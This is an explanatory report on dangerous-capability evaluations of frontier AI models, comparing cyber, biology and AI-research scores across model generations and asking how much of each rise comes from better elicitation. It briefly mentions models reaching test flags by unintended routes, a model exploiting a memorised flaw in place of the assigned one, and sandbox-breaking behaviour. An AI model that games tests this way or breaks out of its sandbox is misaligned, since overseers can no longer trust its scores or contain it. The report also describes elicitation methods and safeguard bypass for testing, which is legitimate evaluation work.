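# Dangerous-capability evaluations across model generations: do rising scores show more capable models or better elicitation?

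## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these evaluations concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or AI systems that act and improve themselves outside human control. The companies that build the most advanced models run them before a release, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, distinguishes them from tests of misalignment, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. The distinction matters because a model that does what its user wants can still be dangerous if that user is malicious.

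Developers use the results to decide on safeguards. Several have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add protections or stop. Scores have climbed towards these thresholds from one model generation to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes an internal hacking test in which GPT-6 Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one.

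A higher score can mean that the newer model has more capability, which is what a model can do when someone with stated resources gets the best out of it. It can also mean that evaluators have become better at elicitation, which is getting a trained model to show what it can do. Models and test methods have changed over the same years, so readers cannot tell from a published rise alone what caused it.

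### From a threat to a score

An evaluation starts with a threat, such as a criminal group using a model to break into a company's network. The evaluator then names the ability the threat depends on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this ability the "measurement construct" and advises evaluators to define it before they choose a test. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. The Network wrote it for automatically graded tests, mainly sets of questions, but considers that its practices also apply to many tests of AI agents.

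Evaluators can't have a model attack a real company, so they pick tasks that stand in for the attack. In cybersecurity the usual stand-in is a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a format that comes from hacking competitions for people. The organisers build a system with a deliberate weakness and hide a short string of text, the flag, where only a successful intruder can read it. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model on 172 such tasks in four categories: attacks on web applications, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), remote exploitation and cryptography. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also uses the format, with a suite of 95 tasks according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

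In a simple web task, the model might get the address of a website on an isolated network and a command line to reach it. It reads the pages and finds that the login form passes whatever a visitor types directly to the database. It writes an input that makes the database return an administrator's password, logs in, opens a protected file and submits the string it finds there. A program then checks whether the string is correct.

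Much of the appeal of capture-the-flag challenges is that nobody has to judge the quality of the attack, but a model can reach the flag by a route the designers didn't intend. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges built on known software flaws, OpenAI therefore counted a success only if the model retrieved the flag and a second AI system confirmed that the model had used the intended flaw. OpenAI gave no credit for partial progress.

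Evaluation tasks may not represent the real threat well. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but that real attacks do not come from a standard set. A test may overstate a model's ability because nobody is defending the target. Even AISI's larger simulated networks lack some of the defences of real ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A test may also understate a model's ability, because a real setting can allow approaches that no evaluator thought to try.

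The evaluator also has to choose which version of the model to test. Developers train the version they release to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal is little evidence of what the model can do. They therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version without that training. Anthropic did this when it tested Claude Opus 5 on automated influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused, while the helpful-only version performed well below the level an autonomous operation would need.

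A language model on its own only produces text, so it is run inside a scaffold, also called a harness. This program carries out the commands the model writes, feeds back the output and repeats the cycle until the model submits a flag or uses up its token budget. The token budget is the maximum amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* bases its trend on runs with a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. The tasks, scaffold, budget, number of attempts, feedback and scoring rule together make up the protocol.

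Because a model can solve a task once and fail it the next time, evaluators usually run each task several times and report an average success rate, often by level of difficulty. Finally, they compare the score with a threshold. In biology, OpenAI sets provisional numerical thresholds, several of them taken from human experts' scores. It defines its highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical, in words rather than numbers. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

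The percentage of flags a model captures does not directly show whether it meets that description. OpenAI combined benchmark scores with long trials supervised by its own experts before it concluded that Astra meets the threshold. Earlier, OpenAI had written only that it could not rule this out.

### The levers of elicitation

An evaluator who keeps the model and the tasks fixed can still change many other parts of the test. The easiest to change is the prompt, the written instructions given to the model. A model may not know the current date or how its own tools work, and METR (2024), a research non-profit that tests AI agents, treats such gaps as faults that a few standard lines of text can fix. Prompts can also be fitted too closely to the test tasks, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators adjust them on one part of the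 tasks, typically 70–80%, and report the score from a part they have not looked at.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access as tools for the model. For a hacking task, the evaluator might add a debugger, which lets the model observe a program's behaviour as it runs instead of having to infer it.

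Besides passing commands back and forth, the scaffold can summarise earlier work when the transcript gets too long for the model to process at once, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's ideas. In its expert-supervised trials, OpenAI let Astra direct up to 64 subordinate agents.

If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which evaluators call pass@*k*. With *p* at 20%, four tries raise the chance to 59%. Pass@*k* fairly reflects what an attacker could do on a CTF task, because the flag shows which try worked. It is less suited to laboratory procedures, because someone with four candidates has no such signal to show which one works.

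A larger token budget lets the model test more ideas before the run ends. AISI deliberately keeps its limit low, at 2.5 million tokens, but has allowed up to 100 million in its simulated networks.

In fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model a little further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its weights, the numerical values that training sets. METR recommends at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* includes the same fine-tuning in its checklist, along with using a helpful-only model and removing any filters that act while the model is running.

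The way evaluators count refusals can move a score across a threshold without any change in the model. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge that a biological attack would require. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%. Those figures correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran its own tests on Astra, leaves refused questions out of the count. That rule would make the result 38 out of 44, or 86%.

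Using a helpful-only model avoids this arithmetic but does not guarantee a higher score. On a task about the effects of mutations in a human protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and its ordinary version scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher figure.

How much effort an evaluator should put into elicitation depends on which actors it is worried about. The UK AI Security Institute relates elicitation to the skill, knowledge and computing power of different malicious actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of company policies, quotes one that similarly commits to elicitation that reflects the resources of the actors in each threat scenario. The assessors gave the company credit for this link but wanted to know what resources it had assumed. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the elicitation was strong enough.

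### Why a score is normally a lower bound

Changing any test setting can change the score that the same model weights produce, so a score describes a model and a protocol together. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim without its settings is really a claim about "a testing configuration". Papers often omit these settings. Of the audit's full-text articles on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on or off.

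Success in an evaluation is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. A model that captures a flag by the intended route has shown that it can do so. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor prompt, lacked a tool or run out of budget. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its best. They cite a case in which a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of software flaws from 5% to 71%.

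*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes a model's observed abilities as an inner region that grows with better elicitation. The distance from that region to an outer boundary represents what is still unknown. This distance resembles what evaluators call the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better elicitation.

OpenAI describes its evaluation results as a lower bound on capability because further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could raise the scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested larger token budgets with a single scaffold, calls its findings a conservative lower bound for the same reason.

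METR's guidelines are meant to narrow the gap by sorting failures into three types. A "spurious" failure, such as an ethical refusal or a truncated prompt, has little to do with underlying ability and can be removed by a small fix that works on nearly all tasks. The evaluator should fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, has no obvious fix and still counts if a genuine effort to remove it doesn't work. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two: a fix that helps on one task would hurt performance on others. METR published the guidelines before it had carried out a full evaluation this way, and called them informed guesses.

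Some errors push a score upwards. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may exploit a loophole in the test. ExploitBench gives models known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine to exploit. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different historical flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI suspects that memories of historical flaws inflated Astra's score of 100%.

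### Dividing a rise between model and elicitation

S(model, elicitation) is the score a model gets under a given level of elicitation. The smallest useful comparison has two models and two levels of elicitation, which makes four scores. The numbers here are invented.

| | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 60% |

Suppose a developer tested the old model with the simple scaffold and small budget it had at the time, and the new model with a better scaffold and a larger budget. It would publish scores of 20% and 60%, a rise of 40 points. Nobody would know the 30% or 35% scores unless someone ran the extra tests.

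The four scores give two ways to divide the rise from 20% to 60% between the model and elicitation. If the model changes first, the score rises to 35%, and stronger elicitation then raises it to 60%, so the model accounts for 15 points and elicitation for 25. If elicitation improves first, the old model's score rises to 30%, and switching to the new model then raises it to 60%, so elicitation accounts for 10 points and the model for 30.

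The routes disagree because strong elicitation is worth 10 points to the old model and 25 to the new one. The difference is the interaction:

S(new, strong) − S(new, weak) − S(old, strong) + S(old, weak) = 60 − 35 − 30 + 20 = 15 points.

These 15 points appear only when both changes happen together. The model's share is 30 points if they are credited to the model and 15 if they are credited to elicitation. The four scores give no reason to prefer either choice. A common compromise is to average the two results, which gives 22.5 points to the model and 17.5 to elicitation. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. Here it splits the interaction equally, but other rules would be just as consistent with the data.

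Narrower questions do have single answers. The new model adds 30 points for an attacker who already has good tools, and the old test understated the old model by 10 points.

Such interactions occur in practice. The UK AI Security Institute reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If the new model had scored 48% with strong elicitation, the interaction would have been 3 percentage points. But elicitation would have multiplied the odds of success by the same factor, about 1.7, for both models, so there would have been no interaction on the scale of odds.

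Each lever that changes alongside the model makes it harder to divide a score increase among its causes. The model and all seven levers make eight changes, which can be applied in 40,320 different orders. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate why publicly available figures are poorly suited to this task. They started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a programming benchmark and multiplied together the fractions of performance that remain when a tester goes without reasoning, a better scaffold, tools and so on. The product was about 12% of the best performance. They caution that the factors interact and that four of them also include a change of model. For instance, their scaffold factor of 0.53 compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

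In the table, re-testing the old model with better tools measures the rise from 20% to 30%. Testing both models under one fixed protocol measures the rise from 20% to 35% if the protocol is weak, or from 30% to 60% if it is strong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but says that whether prompts and settings should also be identical depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so identical instructions do not guarantee equally good elicitation.

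### Post-training and the edge of the model

All this assumes that we can tell where the model stops and elicitation starts. Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. Post-training changes the weights, so in that sense it produces a different model. But it may only bring out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, in which case it resembles elicitation.

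Evaluators define elicitation differently. The UK AI Security Institute defines it as work done after a model has been trained to unlock or enhance its latent abilities, so the developer's own post-training counts as part of the model. METR counts fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and general agency as elicitation, and classes failures caused by too little of it as spurious. On METR's view, a developer who adds such training between two generations has removed an obstacle to an ability that the older model already had.

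METR's position is most persuasive when the training is light. If a few examples stop a model from abandoning tasks halfway, and the improvement carries over to nearly every kind of task, those examples are very unlikely to have taught it how to break into a server. The argument is weaker for heavier training. OpenAI writes that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, teaches its models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Most people would say that a model that could not recognise its mistakes before that training lacked an ability. A test score cannot show whether the training created the skill or uncovered it.

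The boundary may also move over time. Barnett and Thiergart tentatively suggest that future systems may need less scaffolding because developers will train them directly for long tasks. The model itself would then do work that an evaluator's program once did.

In this report, changes the developer ships in the model itself count as part of the model, and changes the evaluator makes count as elicitation. Post-training in a released model is therefore part of the model. A helpful-only version counts as elicitation because developers make it for testing and do not ship it. A scaffold also counts as elicitation, even if the developer sells it, because an evaluator can run an older model inside it.

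The convention is easy to apply, but it credits the model with too much of the gain. If a developer trains the next release to do something evaluators used to prompt for, the convention counts the resulting gain as a more capable model rather than better elicitation, even though a skilled user could already have got it from the old model.

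## What developers and government institutes report from one model to the next

When a company releases an advanced model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, repeated several dangerous-capability evaluations in its cards between May and September 2026, so readers can compare successive models on the same tests.

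The scores come from two lines of Anthropic models. Opus models are available to the general public. Mythos models are usually stronger at hacking, and only people and organisations Anthropic has vetted get direct access to them. Mythos 5 appeared in June, between Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July, so the newest model was not always the strongest.

### The published scores

One of the cyber tests uses Firefox 147, which has flaws that Mozilla fixed in the next version. The model receives 50 categories of crashes found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and has to work out which crashes give it useful control over the browser's memory. It then has to build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which would normally confine an attacker who got this far.

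OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which divides an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 steps called capability flags. The steps range from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic gives the model it tests 41 known flaws.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions with images. Human experts average 0.221 on it.

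These results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. The exploit columns count complete exploits, and a dash means no score appears in either card's text.

| Model | Date of card | Firefox 147 (250 attempts) | ExploitBench (410 attempts) | VCT, older version | VCT, updated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 22 (8.8%) | 2 | 0.47 | – |
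| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 221 (88.4%) | 132 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 131 (52.4%) | 99 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 245 (98.0%) | 222 | – | 0.58 |

Within the Opus line, the Firefox success rate rose from 8.8% to 52.4% in two months. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and thinks the model's hacking skill probably comes from general improvement.

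The size of the rise depends on what the evaluator counts. On ExploitBench, complete exploits went from 2 for Opus 4.8 to 99 for Opus 5, but the average number of flags per attempt only nearly doubled, from 5.56 to 10.14. Opus 4.8 often got part of the way to a complete exploit, and a count of complete exploits excludes that partial progress.

The next table lists the protocols. "Not stated" means that a detail is missing from the July and September cards, though it may appear in earlier ones, where Anthropic described some of its tests more fully.

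| Test | Scaffold | Attempts | Budget | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Container with Firefox's JavaScript engine; rest not stated | 5 per crash category | Not stated | Final version, safeguards off |
| ExploitBench | Supplied by the benchmark's authors | 5 per flaw in each of two conditions | 300 turns; token limit not stated | Final version, safeguards off |
| VCT | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Opus 5: best-scoring version. Mythos 5.1: final or earlier helpful-only version, not stated which |

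Even a stated token budget can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 originally gave "a 1M token limit" in one section, which the company corrected to "an unlimited token budget" six days after the card's date. Anyone who had used the original figure to test another model for comparison would have given that model a smaller budget than Opus 4.8 had.

### Whether the older models took the same test

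Anthropic describes the Firefox test in September almost word for word as it did in July, and repeats the July counts of 221 and 131 for the older models. The company almost certainly carried the old results over, because 250 new attempts would be very unlikely to produce identical counts. If the unstated settings also stayed the same, the Firefox column compares different models under the same level of elicitation, like the rise from 20% to 35% in the previous section's invented two-by-two table.

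Such a comparison is good evidence that the newer model does better under that protocol. It doesn't show how many exploits Opus 4.8 would have produced with a better scaffold or a larger budget. And if Anthropic raised the token limit between cards without saying so, the comparison mixes the effect of the newer model with the effect of the higher limit.

ExploitBench comes closer to filling all four cells, because Anthropic ran it in two conditions. In one, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, whenever the model stopped early without a complete exploit, the scaffold told it to keep trying. The average numbers of flags were:

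| | Uninterrupted attempt | Told to keep trying |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 9.62 | 10.14 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 11.80 | 12.61 |

From the top left to the bottom right, where both the model and the prompt change, the score rises by 2.99 flags. The model accounts for 2.18 of them (73%) if it changes first, and 2.47 (83%) if the prompt changes first. The extra prompt accounts for the remaining 0.81 or 0.52.

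A reminder to keep trying is a mild form of elicitation, and a new scaffold or fine-tuning could matter far more. It's also not quite certain that the protocol stayed fixed. In July, Anthropic raised the time limit for each run from 5 to 12 hours so that runs would reach the 300-turn limit first, and the September card doesn't mention the time limit.

Changing a test's protocol can reverse the order of two models' scores, as happened on the virology test. Before the September card, Anthropic updated its version of VCT to support newer models' settings for reasoning and effort, and it reported scores for two older models on the updated version. Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, and Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55.

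On the updated test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Opus 5's July score, from the older version, was 0.59, so comparing it directly with Mythos 5.1's September score would show a slight fall instead of a rise. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, since changing the software moved each score by about as much as changing the model did. The 9-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the older version is harder to explain this way.

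Some protocols change with the model even when their description stays the same. On ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses, an AI judge decides whether the model exploited the intended flaw. Anthropic uses the model under test as its own judge, so the grader changes with each new model. The new grader might be stricter or more lenient than the last, and readers can't distinguish a change in grading from a change in hacking skill using the published totals.

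Anthropic also limits ExploitGym runs to two or six hours rather than to a number of tokens, which favours faster models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models released on 9 November write up to 30% faster than their predecessors. They could therefore fit more work into the same time limit.

Different tests can also rank the same models differently. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks and, in findings that Anthropic reprints, judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 was well behind. For example, it completed 33.7% of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, while Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. The institute's networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can get through them without the skill in building exploits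 that separates the two models on Firefox.

### The model tested and the model released

During training, developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, and often test several of them. They may publish a score from a copy they never release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that some snapshots of the model did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. For many dangerous-capability evaluations, the company gave the score of whichever snapshot did best, as it did for the automated biology tests of Opus 5. This is a sensible precaution for a company that wants to know the worst case, but it can make the released model look more capable than it is, and the scores together may show a combination of strengths that no single snapshot has.

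Reporting the best score from several snapshots also tends to overstate a model's ability, because the best score is partly luck. If four snapshots were equally capable and their errors were independent, the highest of their four scores would on average be about one standard error above their true ability. Snapshots of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, which would reduce the effect. Still, a developer that tests more snapshots of each new model than of the last will tend to report higher scores even if the models don't improve.

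An early snapshot can also be weaker than the release. Most of the experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic suspects that the flaws they found, such as overoptimistic plans, were more pronounced in that version than in the release, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in its assessment.

With the next model, the difference was reversed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement that the early version METR received "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". An outside test of that version would overstate the released model's ability.

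### Refusals and blocked requests

Anthropic releases each recent Mythos model in a second configuration, called Fable, for the general public. Fable has the same weights but adds classifiers, which are separate programs that check for dangerous requests. When they flag a request, an older model usually answers it instead.

The older model used for Fable 5.1's cyber requests is Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently across all its cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable. On the Firefox test, this implies that the same weights would produce about 22 complete exploits in 250 attempts when run as Fable and 245 when run as Mythos. That gap is larger than the gap between any two successive models in the table, and none of it comes from the underlying model.

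Outside testers without special access would therefore often be measuring Opus 4.8 while believing they were measuring Fable. Changes to the classifiers could also look like progress. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, so the drop should be mainly in blocks on harmless or borderline requests. Scores on a test made of such requests could rise simply because the classifiers blocked fewer of them.

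Developers avoid most of this by testing with safeguards off, but refusals can also come from the model's own training. On the biology tests for known weapons, refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores enough that Anthropic took several results from the earlier helpful-only version. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this affects its conclusions, but some of the scores are still lower bounds even with the helpful-only version.

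### Tests that models have outgrown

Mythos 5.1 failed 5 of 250 attempts on the Firefox benchmark, so its successor can gain at most two percentage points, however much better it is. Anthropic had already dropped another saturated cyber benchmark, CyberGym, because the best models scored at or near the maximum.

Percentage scores understate differences between models near the top of a scale. The Firefox score rose by 9.6 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, much less than the 43.6 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. But failures fell from 29 to 5 between the Mythos models, and the odds of success rose more than sixfold. The odds rose about elevenfold between the Opus models, so the two gains are much closer in size when measured by odds.

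A harder version of a task can reveal a difference between models that the original did not. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research, the model has to speed up the code that trains a language model. On the original version, the average speedups were close, at 69.61 times for Mythos 5 and 68.54 for Opus 5. On a later version that starts from already optimised code, Opus 5 achieved 14.19 times and Mythos 5 achieved 8.36. The later version also uses a more neutral prompt, which may account for part of the gap.

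Developers can also keep a test useful by scoring a different part of it. OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test built on Google's project of the same name, asks models to find and exploit flaws in open-source software. In Anthropic's results, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 made at least some progress on 80.0%, 79.4% and 78.7% of the targets, respectively, which suggests no improvement. But on the hardest step, taking control of what the program does next, they succeeded on 13, 4 and 17 targets.

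The choice of score can also exaggerate a difference. On a task in which models design RNA sequences, Anthropic added two measures because they better separated its most recent models. A measure chosen for that reason will show larger gaps. Anthropic kept the original measures for its comparison with human participants, which limits the problem.

Anthropic published results for Mythos 5.2 on CVE Rediscovery, a set of 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with safeguards disabled, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, which puts the older model at about 78%. In order of release, the scores are about 78% for Mythos 5.1 (1 September), 81% for Opus 5.5 (22 September) and 90% for Mythos 5.2 (9 November).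 Because the flaws are public, more recent training data may include information about more of them.

Work on real software has no fixed maximum score, but its difficulty changes. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws in Firefox, although each round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs. The harder target would make a doubling more impressive, but Mozilla had worked with successive Claude models all year and may have become better at using them.

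### How developers decided whether a model had crossed a threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 in the model's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September.

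The CB-1 decision is partly a precaution. Anthropic had put Mythos 5.1 in the same category three weeks earlier, and wrote of that model that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. Mythos 5.1's scores are evidence that it does. It more than doubled the experts' average on VCT and scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the company's mark of 0.80 for notable performance. But these marks only identify results worth attention and do not define CB-1.

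Judgement mattered more for CB-2. Opus 5.5's test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic found no improvement in several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 had reported that it rarely offered new ideas and tended to accept a weak plan until someone challenged it. Multiple-choice questions do not test for either weakness. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the wider biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

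Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was a stronger model than Opus 5, even though Opus 5 matched or slightly beat it on the automated biology tests. Part of its evidence was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one human protein and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

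The experiment is closer to real research than a set of questions is, but three runs are very few, and none of them used the released Opus 5. Getting stuck in checks also seems like a problem a better scaffold might fix, so part of the difference may be an elicitation gap.

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what higher score would have changed its mind. The complaint is fair. If no score would trigger the threshold, readers cannot tell how much a rise in scores matters to the decision. A fixed number would have its own problems, though, because a change of protocol could carry a model across it. Even where a number exists, developers may set it aside. On a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. The company called the result inconclusive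 because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability could no longer rule out a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic had been willing to say that a model could not automate a junior researcher's work if it scored below certain thresholds, and by February Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company turned instead to a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully do that job with current or near-future elicitation and scaffolding. Some thought it might with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, and on one task an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance. By September, Anthropic no longer ran the AI research tests on its newest model.

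Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of its research. thezvi disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 stays below that threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. The estimate concerns a different internal model, though thezvi describes the two as reasonably close in ability.

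In cybersecurity, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two risk tiers because it had not seen the model develop novel ways to attack. The high scores on Firefox, ExploitBench and ExploitGym are limited evidence of whether the model can do so, because in all three tests it starts from a known flaw or crash.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, applying that level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, a decision that relied more on scores and expert-supervised trials. Astra could direct subordinate agents in those trials, so the finding applies to the model with that scaffold.

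## Re-testing one model with better prompts, tools and scaffolds

Researchers can measure part of the elicitation gap by re-testing one model with different prompts, tools and scaffolds. If the score goes up, the earlier test understated the model's capability. A higher score on the re-test doesn't by itself explain a rise between generations, because a better scaffold may help the newer model as much or more.

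### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR published an early experiment of this kind in March 2024. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a broken server, building a small web service or estimating an unfamiliar quantity. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weighting and hacking 2%, so the results mostly concern general skill as an agent. METR hoped they would still give some idea of how scores on dangerous tasks change.

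METR began with a simple scaffold that let the model run Bash and Python commands. With this scaffold, the pretrained model completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release, which had also gone through OpenAI's post-training, completed 30%.

METR then kept the June release and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one. This agent completed 38% of the tasks.

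The 30% and the 38% each have an error margin of about 6 points either way, and the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold, probably because the pretrained model lacked the basic skills of an agent. It had to infer from a short demonstration that it should write a command in the right format, wait for the result and keep working towards a goal. A model that gets any of this wrong fails the task, however much it knows about servers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already been post-trained, so it did not have this problem.

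It is uncertain how close the match is. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, and more work would probably have raised its 5% score. METR also developed its scaffold mainly on GPT-4, then reused it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored higher with a scaffold designed for it, the gain between the two generations was smaller than it appeared.

OpenAI releases its models with post-training already applied, so under the convention adopted earlier, those 25 or so points count as model capability and only the last 8 as elicitation. Developers rarely have a reason to test a model that can't follow instructions, so the 8 points are a better estimate of what scaffold work added at the time.

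METR also ran the June release in two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of LangChain's agent. The model did noticeably worse in both than in METR's simple scaffold. An evaluator who chose either in good faith would have underestimated what the model could do.

### InterCode-CTF from 29% to 95%

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a practice platform for high-school students. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks, or 29%. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They concluded that earlier studies had not shown the full extent of models' abilities.

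Better elicitation does not explain all of the 66-point gap between the two results. Palisade used OpenAI's models instead of Gemini, and it counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The task sets also differed. Palisade dropped 15 tasks, most of which depended on internet resources that no longer existed, and it lists seven more that DeepMind dropped. Those lists would leave DeepMind with 78 tasks rather than 81, so it is unclear exactly which tasks the two groups had in common.

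Palisade's results for GPT-4o are more informative, because they come from one model on one set of 85 tasks.

| Set-up for GPT-4o | Attempts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 1 | 26 |
| Simple baseline | 10 | 43 |
| Reason-then-act prompt, better tools, 30 turns | 5 | 78 |
| The same, with GPT-4o also writing a plan | 5 | 79 |
| The same, with o1-preview writing the plan | 5 | 81 |

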